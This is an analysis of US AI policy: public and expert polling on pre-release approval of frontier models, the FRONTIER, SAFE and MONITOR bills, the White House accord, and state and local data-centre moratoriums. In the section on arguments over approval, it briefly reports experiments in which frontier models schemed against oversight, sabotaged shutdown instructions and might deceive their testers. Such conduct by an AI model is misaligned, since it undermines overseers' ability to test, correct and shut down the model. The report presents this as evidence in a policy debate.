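The institute that wrote the questions and ran the poll wants AI regulated. Its director, Daniel Colson, described the January 2025 results as support for "core policy asks", which is campaign language. But the institute publishes the full wording of every question, and its answer choices mention downsides such as slower innovation. In 2023 it also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the answers were similar. That is reassuring about the panel, but it can't reveal slanted questions, because YouGov used the same wording.

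MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) similarly reports that 74% of voters in a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Such an agency could operate at any level of oversight. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a "vast majority" would require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. These would be mandatory, but the government would not necessarily write them. In July, Baeza Garcia's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. This is mandatory testing at most, unless the agency can also act when a model fails.

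### Whom the public would trust

An approval regime needs a body to grant approvals. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that the research organisation RAND ran in March and April 2025. Nearly half (48%) rated the importance of having a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems at ten out of ten, and 78% rated it at least six.

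The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. The US government and private firms each had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have chosen it because they trusted nobody on the list. That would fit with the low confidence in government regulation that Pew found.

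The study also treats the answers as views on oversight, although the question was about running the systems. Most people are happy for Boeing to build aircraft and a government agency to certify them. Someone who felt the same way about AI had to choose between the company and the government, and either answer would misrepresent their view.

People who cared more about monitoring were somewhat more open to choosing the US government. For each extra point that a respondent gave to the importance of monitoring, the estimated odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" rose by about 12%. The odds rose by about 23% for a multinational partnership and fell by about 9% for private firms. Respondents who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI also leaned towards the US government and American companies.

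A national approval regime would therefore start with strong public demand for checks but only lukewarm trust in the government to carry them out. A bill that relies on independent testing organisations might suit public opinion better than one that puts federal officials in charge, but this is a guess that polls have not yet tested.

### What specialists support

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, sent the classic expert survey on testing to 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports that 98% agreed that the leading companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models.

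Agreement that high is rare in any survey, but all fifty statements concerned what companies should do, so a respondent who opposed every new law could have agreed with them all. The result is strong evidence that these specialists wanted testing, but it doesn't show whether they wanted anyone to require it. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and were unlikely to include people who thought the whole subject overblown.

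Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts, including specialists in AI safety, weapons, critical infrastructure, democracy and discrimination, to rate 27 measures. The experts gave the highest ratings to outside audits and risk assessments before deployment, and to the sharing of incident reports. This is better evidence than the 2023 survey because the respondents came from a wider range of fields. However, experts can think audits work without thinking that a regulator should have to read the audit before a model is released.

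The newest results cover only related questions. Some of the AI researchers who favoured slowing or stopping frontier development in the November 2026 survey may support approval as a way to do that, while others may see it as paperwork that wouldn't slow the race. Congressional aides prefer government regulation to industry regulation, but that rules out only the least strict options. Specialists therefore clearly support testing before release, but their support for compulsory approval is much less certain than the public's.

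### The arguments over approval

The main argument for approval is that it happens before any harm is done. A fine is a reasonable response to a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it is little use against a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because no company could pay for the damage and the model may already be on thousands of computers.

Supporters also want someone other than the developer to check models. On 16 September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations, including Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits (ARI 2026). They complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They called their demands a minimum but did not ask for approval before release, so even much of the campaign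 for regulation is asking Congress for mandatory testing and standards first.

The hardest objection to answer is that the tests aren't good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal regulation, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". If nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, a regulator has to approve models on weak evidence or refuse them all. Approval on weak evidence could be worse than no approval process if customers take it as a guarantee of safety.

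The AI Policy Institute cites, as evidence for regulation, experiments in which frontier models schemed against oversight and sabotaged instructions to shut down. These experiments also raise doubts about government approval, because a model that can deceive its testers might pass a test it should fail.

Supporters can reply that a poor test still catches careless companies, and that companies will pay for better methods once their releases depend on them. They can also introduce the measures in stages. A law could require testing immediately, turn the tests into standards when they are good enough, and add approval last. The blueprint's critics at the institute similarly argue that its requirements form a sequence with unstated prerequisites.

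Delay is a simpler problem. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a two-month review could erase most of a company's lead. A deadline would help, but somebody has to decide what happens when it passes. If the model is then approved automatically, the government is left with only the power to block releases, and an overworked agency will let models through. If the model stays blocked, the deadline does little to prevent delay.

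Approval at release can also come too late. Companies use new models internally for months before release, including to write code and do research, and several of the incidents that alarmed Congress in 2026 involved models that nobody outside had access to. A release rule would not have covered them. Checking models before internal use would, but it involves officials in a company's daily research, which increases both delays and objections.

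Another risk is capture, where a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. Large firms can afford compliance departments. If approval cost $5 million per model, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $10 billion and 25% from a start-up with $20 million. To address this, the July version of the FRONTIER Act varied its duties by developer size. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, told Ripon Advance that it covered only a "handful of companies".

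Large firms can also influence a bill's text before it becomes law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. If he is right, Anthropic was apparently asking for lenient rules for itself, whereas the traditional worry about regulatory capture is that big companies will ask for strict rules to keep out small rivals.

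Open models are the hardest case for an approval rule. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and modify them, and the developer cannot recall them. Critics say that no developer could guarantee to a regulator how strangers will use such a model, so an approval rule would amount to a ban on powerful open models, which many researchers and small firms depend on. Supporters answer that these releases should be checked in advance because they cannot be reversed. Both points are right. A size threshold would exempt most open models today, but the more capable ones would cross it as the technology improves. An American rule would also not stop anyone from downloading a foreign model.

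In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Daniel Castro warns that expansive safety rules, together with pauses and heavy taxes, risk constraining American companies and limiting the economic benefits of AI. He would rather have the government fund safety research and support its existing AI testing centre. This approach would keep testing voluntary but increase its budget.

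### What the White House has done

The administration has kept government review voluntary, at least on paper. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review, which Roll Call (2026) described as voluntary. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan called the order an important step and said that many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

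The reviews may be less voluntary than they look. Hashim and colleagues describe a licensing bill now in the Senate as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". Later in June the government cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, and a company that saw this may not feel free to decline a review. An informal approval regime like this has most of the drawbacks of a formal one and also lacks published criteria and a clear way to appeal.

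The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

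That is harsh but mostly fair, since the companies choose and pay their auditors, and an audit of a company's procedures needn't involve testing a particular model. The accord is still more than a photo opportunity, because the administration has given the companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and it will soon be clear whether they complied. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was also considering making the commitments legally binding. Compulsory audits would move the accord up to about the second rung.

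### The three bills

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what happens before the government blocks a model.

| Measure | Rung | Who does the testing | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies and the auditors they hire | Signed by six companies |
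| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Mandatory testing, with a power to block | Independent verification organisations | No formal Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act | Mandatory standards, with a power to block | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft, one Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Approval | Independent verification organisations | Announced on 3 December, no Republican sponsor |

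Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act is the mildest proposal because it contains no binding federal safety standards, so it would fall short of the minimum in the September letter to the Senate. It is still far stronger than the accord because it includes a power to block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three with full licensing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and argued that only a law could impose them on every company. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the bill on 3 December.

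The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Under the later draft, government evaluators would test models before internal as well as public deployment, so testing would cover dangerous models that are never released. Developers would also be liable when their models do unintended things that harm third parties.

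Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, even though MONITOR is on a higher rung. This makes sense because the ladder ranks bills by who has to give permission, while how demanding a licence is depends on the test a model must pass. An agency that approves everything within a week constrains companies less than a strict standard checked by an on-site evaluator. SAFE would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which no ordinary release licence does.

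### What stands between the bills and enactment

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed keeping advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Energy Department would run the tests. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the minimum fine as $1 million a day and shows no action on the bill since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Despite bipartisan sponsors and favorable polls, the bill was still in committee in June 2026 and had not received a vote.

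The sponsors of the new bills will have to reintroduce them in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists her six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. Having her own framework makes her more likely to schedule a hearing, but she may want to write her own bill.

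Every version still needs Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then Trump's signature. He could point to the accord as proof that a law is unnecessary. But if the White House makes the accord binding, he will have accepted compulsory audits in principle, and the argument will be about how much more to require.

It is not yet clear whether Jay Obernolte will return to the FRONTIER Act now that Trahan has dropped most of the limits on state laws. If he does, the bill has the best prospects of the three, because it requires the least of companies and resembles what six of them have already promised to do.

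MONITOR still needs its first Republican backer. The Hawley bill shows that at least one Republican senator was willing to support approval in 2025, so finding one is possible, but a licensing regime invites objections about delay, regulatory capture and China all at once. SAFE already has a Republican backer in Maloy, but it isn't yet a formal bill. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still taking advice on the text and working with the relevant committees. SAFE's liability rules will probably attract the heaviest lobbying, because they could cost companies money even when the regulator is satisfied.

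The available forecasts are only indirectly relevant to these bills. The LEAP panel gave even odds of a restricted release by 2030, but that could happen without any of them passing. Hashim's prediction that a stronger bill will pass in early 2027 is more relevant, but it doesn't include a probability.

Even if SAFE passed, most of it wouldn't take effect straight away. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill was signed, or in September 2028 if Trump signed it in March 2027. The AI Policy Institute cites measurements showing that the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Even at the slower rate, the first models the evaluators examined would handle tasks about six times as long as those handled by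 the models Congress had in mind when it voted.

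## Moratoriums on new data centres

Bills on frontier models are still pending in Congress, but local officials in most states and the governors of New York and Oregon have already taken steps to pause new data centres. These moratoriums have kept spreading even though several prominent policy specialists think they are a bad idea.

A moratorium usually stops officials from issuing permits. Existing data centres keep running, and developers that already have all their permits can generally keep building. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes most local moratoriums as pauses while officials write development standards. Caltech (2026) found that almost all county bans are short, although Royalton, Vermont, has a five-year one. In Monterey Park, California, 86% of voters approved a ban on new centres, according to the Miami Herald's *Map Shows Where Data Center Bans Could Strike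 Next*.

States and localities can restrict new data centres without Congress because they control most of the permits for the land, water and electricity that data centres need. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* identifies zoning as the main local tool. Many counties used to allow data centres automatically on suitable land and now require a special permit, with noise studies and public hearings. Opponents need only three votes on a five-member county board, whereas a federal bill has to get through both chambers of Congress, the filibuster and the president. But some states have started to overrule their local governments.

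The number of local moratoriums depends on what counts as one. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* (August 2026) cites a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres. That count includes restrictions that fall short of a ban, so it shouldn't be quoted as a number of moratoriums. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, most of them successfully.

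Legislators in 15 states introduced moratorium bills in the 2025–26 sessions, according to a memo by the North Dakota Legislature (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, she said she would have signed it if it had exempted one already-approved data centre. In October, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium.

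### How New York got its moratorium

Environmental and consumer groups began the campaign. By December 2025, more than 50 New York groups had called for a full moratorium (Food & Water Watch, *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country*). In February 2026, Democratic legislators introduced a bill to freeze state and local approvals for three years (French, 2026, *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction*). Supporters rallied at the Capitol in May and then lobbied more than 50 legislative offices.

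A three-year moratorium proved too long, so in early June legislative leaders replaced the bill with a broader one that had a one-year moratorium, which Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called a compromise (WAMC, *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers*, 2026). The Senate passed it on 4 June by 44 votes to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Each chamber had two votes more than needed to override a veto, which takes 42 senators and 100 Assembly members.

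*New York state gets one step closer to a data center moratorium* (Dalban, 2026) describes the opposition to the bill. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a freeze would signal that the state was "closed for business", and the Business Council of New York State called the bill's mandates unworkable. The head of the pipe trades union objected only to the freeze, because his members had trained for years to build such facilities. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, replied that data centres create few jobs for the money they cost.

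The decision then fell to Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat seeking re-election, who had said in the spring that municipalities should decide. On 14 July, instead of signing the bill, she issued Executive Order No. 62, which let her set the terms herself. Her staff told Axios that an order was the quickest route and that she was still negotiating with legislators (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026).

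Hochul's order covers data centres that use or could use at least 50 megawatts, very roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. The bill's threshold would be 20 megawatts. Under the order, the state's environmental department stops processing discretionary permits, which officials may refuse, such as some for wetlands, air and water. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It doesn't affect local permits, so a large project that needs no discretionary state permit could still go ahead (see the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, 2026).

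According to Quartz (2026), the pause ends when the state finishes its new standards, or after one year at most. Davis Wright Tremaine says the end depends on an environmental impact study, for which the order sets no deadline. The bill has a similar weakness, since it would freeze permits for one year but allow eighteen months for its study, so permits could resume before the study is finished.

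Hochul's stated reasons for the moratorium were practical. She said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and also mentioned water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The order cites grid reliability and capacity, consumer bills, freshwater and the environment (Thompson Hine, 2026, *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*).

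A pause was easier to adopt in New York than it would be in Virginia, because New York had hardly any large data centres (Izaguirre 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). But developers had asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, and Hochul's staff expected the order to affect projects that still needed state permits, possibly including a $19.4 billion one in Genesee County.

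The broader bill was still on its way to Governor Hochul's desk on 2 December, when its supporters rallied for her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

### What the polls measure

Two good national polls from early 2026 seem to conflict on how many Americans oppose a data centre near them. Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults by telephone whether they would "strongly favor, somewhat favor, somewhat oppose, or strongly oppose" the building of "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology". Seventy-one percent were opposed, which news reports often round to 70%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, mostly online, about new data centres in their area and found 49% opposed.

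| Answer | Gallup, 2–18 March | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 48% | 31% |
| Somewhat oppose | 23% | 18% |
| Neutral | not offered | 30% |
| Favour | 27% | 21% |
| No opinion | 3% | not reported |
| Opposed, among those who took a side | 72% | 70% |

Most of the 22-point gap between the Gallup and Annenberg polls comes from Annenberg's neutral option, which 30% of its respondents chose. Gallup's respondents had to lean one way unless they volunteered that they had no opinion, which only 3% did. Among people who took a side, opposition was almost the same in both polls. So seven in ten Americans oppose a local data centre when they have to choose, but about three in ten don't mind much either way.

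The neutral option probably does not explain the difference in strong opposition, because someone who strongly opposes a data centre is unlikely to call themselves neutral. The difference may arise because Gallup's interviewers read out "strongly oppose" last, and people answering by telephone tend to pick the last option they hear.

Opposition to local data centres has since grown to 61% in June and July, up 12 points in four months (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*, 2026).

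None of these questions was about a moratorium. People can oppose a data centre near their home but accept one in the next county, and others may accept one nearby but want a pause until the grid can meet the demand. A July poll of nearly 7,000 Americans by Milltown Partners, a firm that advises AI companies, asked about both a moratorium and local data centres. Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026) reports that 49% supported a moratorium and 16% opposed it, while 34% would oppose a data centre near their home and 38% would support one. At least 15% of the sample must therefore have supported a moratorium without opposing a local data centre.

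In New York, WSHU (2026), a public radio station, reported in June that 53% of Democrats, 40% of Republicans and 40% of independents thought the legislature's moratorium would be good for the state. It also reported that most voters held this view, which would be possible only if more than three-quarters of voters were Democrats. After Hochul acted, the Siena Research Institute (2026) found that 52% of voters called the moratorium the right decision and 25% disagreed.

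Support falls when pollsters offer alternatives. The Empire Center (2026), a New York think tank that opposes the moratorium, found that only a third of likely voters backed a blanket ban when they could instead choose to make data centres build their own power sources or pay to keep other customers' bills down. Conversely, *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds* (Friedman, 2026) reports that 65% of New Jersey voters supported a halt "until New Jersey builds more power plants". A construction union whose members would presumably help to build those plants paid for the poll. Both results suggest that many people want cheaper electricity more than they want fewer data centres.

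### The specialists' arguments

No survey seems to have measured how many specialists support data-centre moratoriums. Writers on the left, right and centre have criticised such moratoriums, but a handful of essays can't show a consensus among energy economists, planners or AI researchers.

The most common criticism is that a pause doesn't fix anything by itself. In a Brookings Institution article, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West argue that governments should hold the companies accountable instead. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls moratoriums a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that could derail innovation and leave disputes over resources unresolved. Georgetown Climate Center also considers them a blunt tool, but it distinguishes three types by their goals. It suggests that openness about resource use and early consultation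 could address many complaints before anyone proposes a moratorium.

This objection is strongest against a town that declares a pause and then does nothing. Hochul, however, required her officials to hold a technical conference by 31 December on connecting large users to the grid, and to publish a proposal by 12 February 2027. If they produce good rules on who pays for new power lines, the pause will have been part of the oversight that its critics want.

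Moratoriums may also just move construction elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. In *Data center expansion and the AI backlash* (Grossmann, 2026), the Purdue researcher Vasundhara Kaul explains that counties with larger non-white populations have more data centres, even after accounting for population, available land and state tax policy. That finding is about where centres are now, not where rejected projects go, but it makes it plausible that those projects will go to places less able to object.

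AI Now, which campaigns for moratoriums, instead sees displacement as a reason for statewide or national bans, since a ban in one county can send the project to the next. Electricity bills are another reason for wider bans, because a new data centre can raise them for everyone the utility serves, including people in towns that refused it. The argument is sound but incomplete. A state ban can push projects into other states, and a national ban could push them abroad.

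Supporters also value moratoriums for the bargaining power they give local governments. Companies sometimes get local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Gay Nicholson of Sustainable Finger Lakes, a group fighting a project in Lansing, New York, complained that volunteer planning boards have to face developers' expensive lawyers. A board that can make a developer wait a year can bargain for information, noise limits or money for the grid. The town of Oneonta adopted a 12-month moratorium after a company proposed rezoning over 150 acres of farmland.

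Local consent is harder to weigh. Residents bear the noise and the loss of land, so they have a good claim to a say. But people who would benefit from the centre, such as pipefitters, may live elsewhere and have no vote in the town.

### AI governance or land use?

The case for moratoriums is mostly about land, water and electricity. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of opponents cited resource use, about a fifth cited quality of life, and about a fifth cited economic costs such as higher bills. Concerns about AI itself made up most of the small remainder. Annenberg's two surveys fit this pattern, because opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between them while views on AI's effects and on regulation hardly changed.

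AI may still add to the hostility. Gallup found that 71% of respondents opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, and noise and water use alone seem unlikely to explain the gap. People may resent a data centre more when they expect AI to take their jobs, even if they cite water use when polled.

Local bans have done little to slow AI so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts in October, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. Developers may build some of the delayed capacity elsewhere. The bans are only part of the resistance, though. Caltech has counted at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021.

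One federal bill would use a halt on data centre construction as a tool of AI governance. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping construction nationwide until Congress passes AI legislation that includes government review of products before release, according to S&P Global (2026), which thought the bill's breadth and vagueness suggested "theatrics". Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) objects from the left that blocking construction is a shortcut and won't create democratic control of AI. The bill would at least give companies that want to build a reason to accept pre-release reviews, whereas a developer turned away from Oneonta can look for a site elsewhere.

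## How much weight polled support can bear

In early 2026, two good polls found 71% and 49% opposition to local data centres. The results differed mostly because only one poll offered a neutral answer. Results on the pace of AI and on government approval also depend on the choices pollsters offer. Since wording can move a result by 20 points, 70% support for an AI rule may reflect either a settled preference or a quick reaction to one sentence. Researchers can tell these apart by changing the question, showing respondents the opposing arguments, or asking the same people again months later.

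### How questions inflate support

Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 agree with almost any statement, 50 want strict rules for AI, and 30 don't. Then 70% would agree that "AI needs strict rules", and 50% would agree that "AI does not need strict rules". According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, less educated and less informed people are more likely to agree regardless of the statement, and offering a choice between two statements works better.

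Agreement bias seems to have little effect on support for strict AI regulation in general. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 58% agreed the government should strictly regulate AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but if habitual agreement made up much of the 58%, support should have been noticeably lower when people had an alternative.

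One-sided wording is a separate problem. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* asked whether people agreed that AI "should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection". Anyone who disagrees seems to be against protecting consumers, and the statement includes no argument against regulation. One-sided information can also lower support. In a randomised experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating AI.

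A survey without a "don't know" option counts people who have never thought about a proposal as supporters or opponents. In a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025), 35% of Americans, and half of independents, said they had read or heard little or nothing about the concerns over AI that it covered. The questionnaire for the Program's February 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prints only "favor" and "oppose" as answers. In that survey, 78% favoured making new AI programs pass a government test and 22% opposed it, but some of them were probably guessing.

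Sponsors choose which questions to ask and which results to put in the headline. In a poll by FIRE, a free-speech group, 39% said that preserving free speech should be the government's top priority in AI laws. FIRE concluded that "most Americans" see it as the central concern, though 39% is not a majority. It also concluded that the public regards regulation of AI in political campaigns as a threat to free expression, but in the Maryland surveys about 80% would ban deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) from campaign advertisements. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) exaggerates in the other direction. The consumer group claims that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but only 12% of adults told CBS in September that AI companies should stop.

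Poll questions can also leave out the trade-offs a goal involves. In a 2,036-person survey for Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when cooperation required the United States to cede control (Axios, *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 2026).

Support for regulation in general holds up better. Logit Group, a survey firm, reports that 78% of Americans favoured more regulation to ensure safety even if it slowed AI, and 68% even if the country fell behind China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* also found a majority for stricter rules when voters had to choose. But people can easily accept a drawback in a poll, and neither question specified how much the country would lose by falling behind.

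### Support after hearing both sides

The Maryland programme's "public consultation" surveys address several of these faults. Respondents read a briefing on a proposal, judge how convincing they find arguments for and against it, and then say whether they favour it. Experts from each side review the text beforehand.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives results from 1,202 adults. The main proposals concerned AI that makes decisions about people, for example on loans or hiring. Between 59% and 69% found each argument against regulating such AI convincing, including that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing. In the end, 79% supported a compulsory government test.

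If 69% of the sample found the most persuasive opposing argument convincing and 79% favoured the test, at least 48% did both, so the supporters were not simply unaware of the case against it.

The 2025 summary reports support only after respondents were given the arguments, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The February 2026 survey of 2,509 adults is a rough substitute for the missing measure of support before the arguments, because its questionnaire includes no arguments before these proposals.

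| Proposal | March 2024 | Summer 2025, after arguments | February 2026, no arguments shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before use | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government on request | 72% | 74% | not released |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 86% |
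| Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 79% |

A difference of up to about four points between the last two surveys could be chance. Support for the government test was nearly the same with and without arguments, which suggests that hearing both sides changes few minds overall. The comparison is imperfect because the programme has not released the 36 questions that came earlier in the 2026 survey, and because some proposals changed. The 2025 audit proposal also required companies to fix any problems, and the 2025 treaty included an international agency to enforce it.

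These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on polls, but they come from volunteers on online panels, with response rates just under 8%. They also don't measure support for approval of frontier models. A test for software that rejects loan applications is a much more familiar idea and is closer to existing rules on discrimination.

### Choosing between packages

Another way to get past easy agreement is to make people give something up. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two packages whose features vary at random. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature attracts people, without asking anyone directly.

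Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and compared three pairs of proposed regulations for each area. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people chose a proposal. An asterisk marks effects that could be due to chance.

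| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Governments instead of firms | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

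The effects look small partly because both packages had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so safety couldn't decide the choice. In the other 57%, a 12.5-point effect means respondents chose the safety package about 61% of the time (0.125 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.22, the gap between 61% and 39%). In the United States, they chose it about 65% of the time. This is a clear preference, but much weaker than the near-unanimous support that a question about safety alone can produce.

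The preference for governments over firms is much shakier. Across the seven countries, people chose a government package over a company one only about 52 or 53% of the time. The preference was three to four points stronger on the second and third topics people saw than on the first, which implies it was close to zero at the start. People may have worked out their view during the survey, or just answered more consistently as it went on.

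Many respondents were not paying close attention. In the United States, 43.5% failed a check in which they were told which answers to tick, although the check was hard. People also chose the first package 56% of the time, so appearing first helped a package almost as much as a promise of safety did. The packages were placed in random order, which stops this from distorting the averages. Preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the attention check.

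In the February 2026 Maryland survey, 77% of Americans favoured working towards an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI. Yet Americans in the conjoint experiment showed no clear preference when choosing between national and international rules. Most would apparently accept a treaty, but they may not prefer one to a national law.

The conjoint experiment can't measure opposition to regulation itself, because every package it offered was a regulation. It also presented "innovation" as an abstract benefit, and a concrete one, such as earlier cancer drugs, might have appealed to more people.

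### Whether familiarity reduces support

The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of the 2,122 US adults surveyed by Johns Hopkins University researchers in 2026 wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. This held across parties and among people with the most positive views of AI. Demand for rules could still fade as people get used to AI.

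People who like AI evidently still want the right to deal with a human clerk, and some may want it because chatbots have frustrated them. But liking AI isn't the same as using it, and a right to a human clerk is very different from rules for AI developers.

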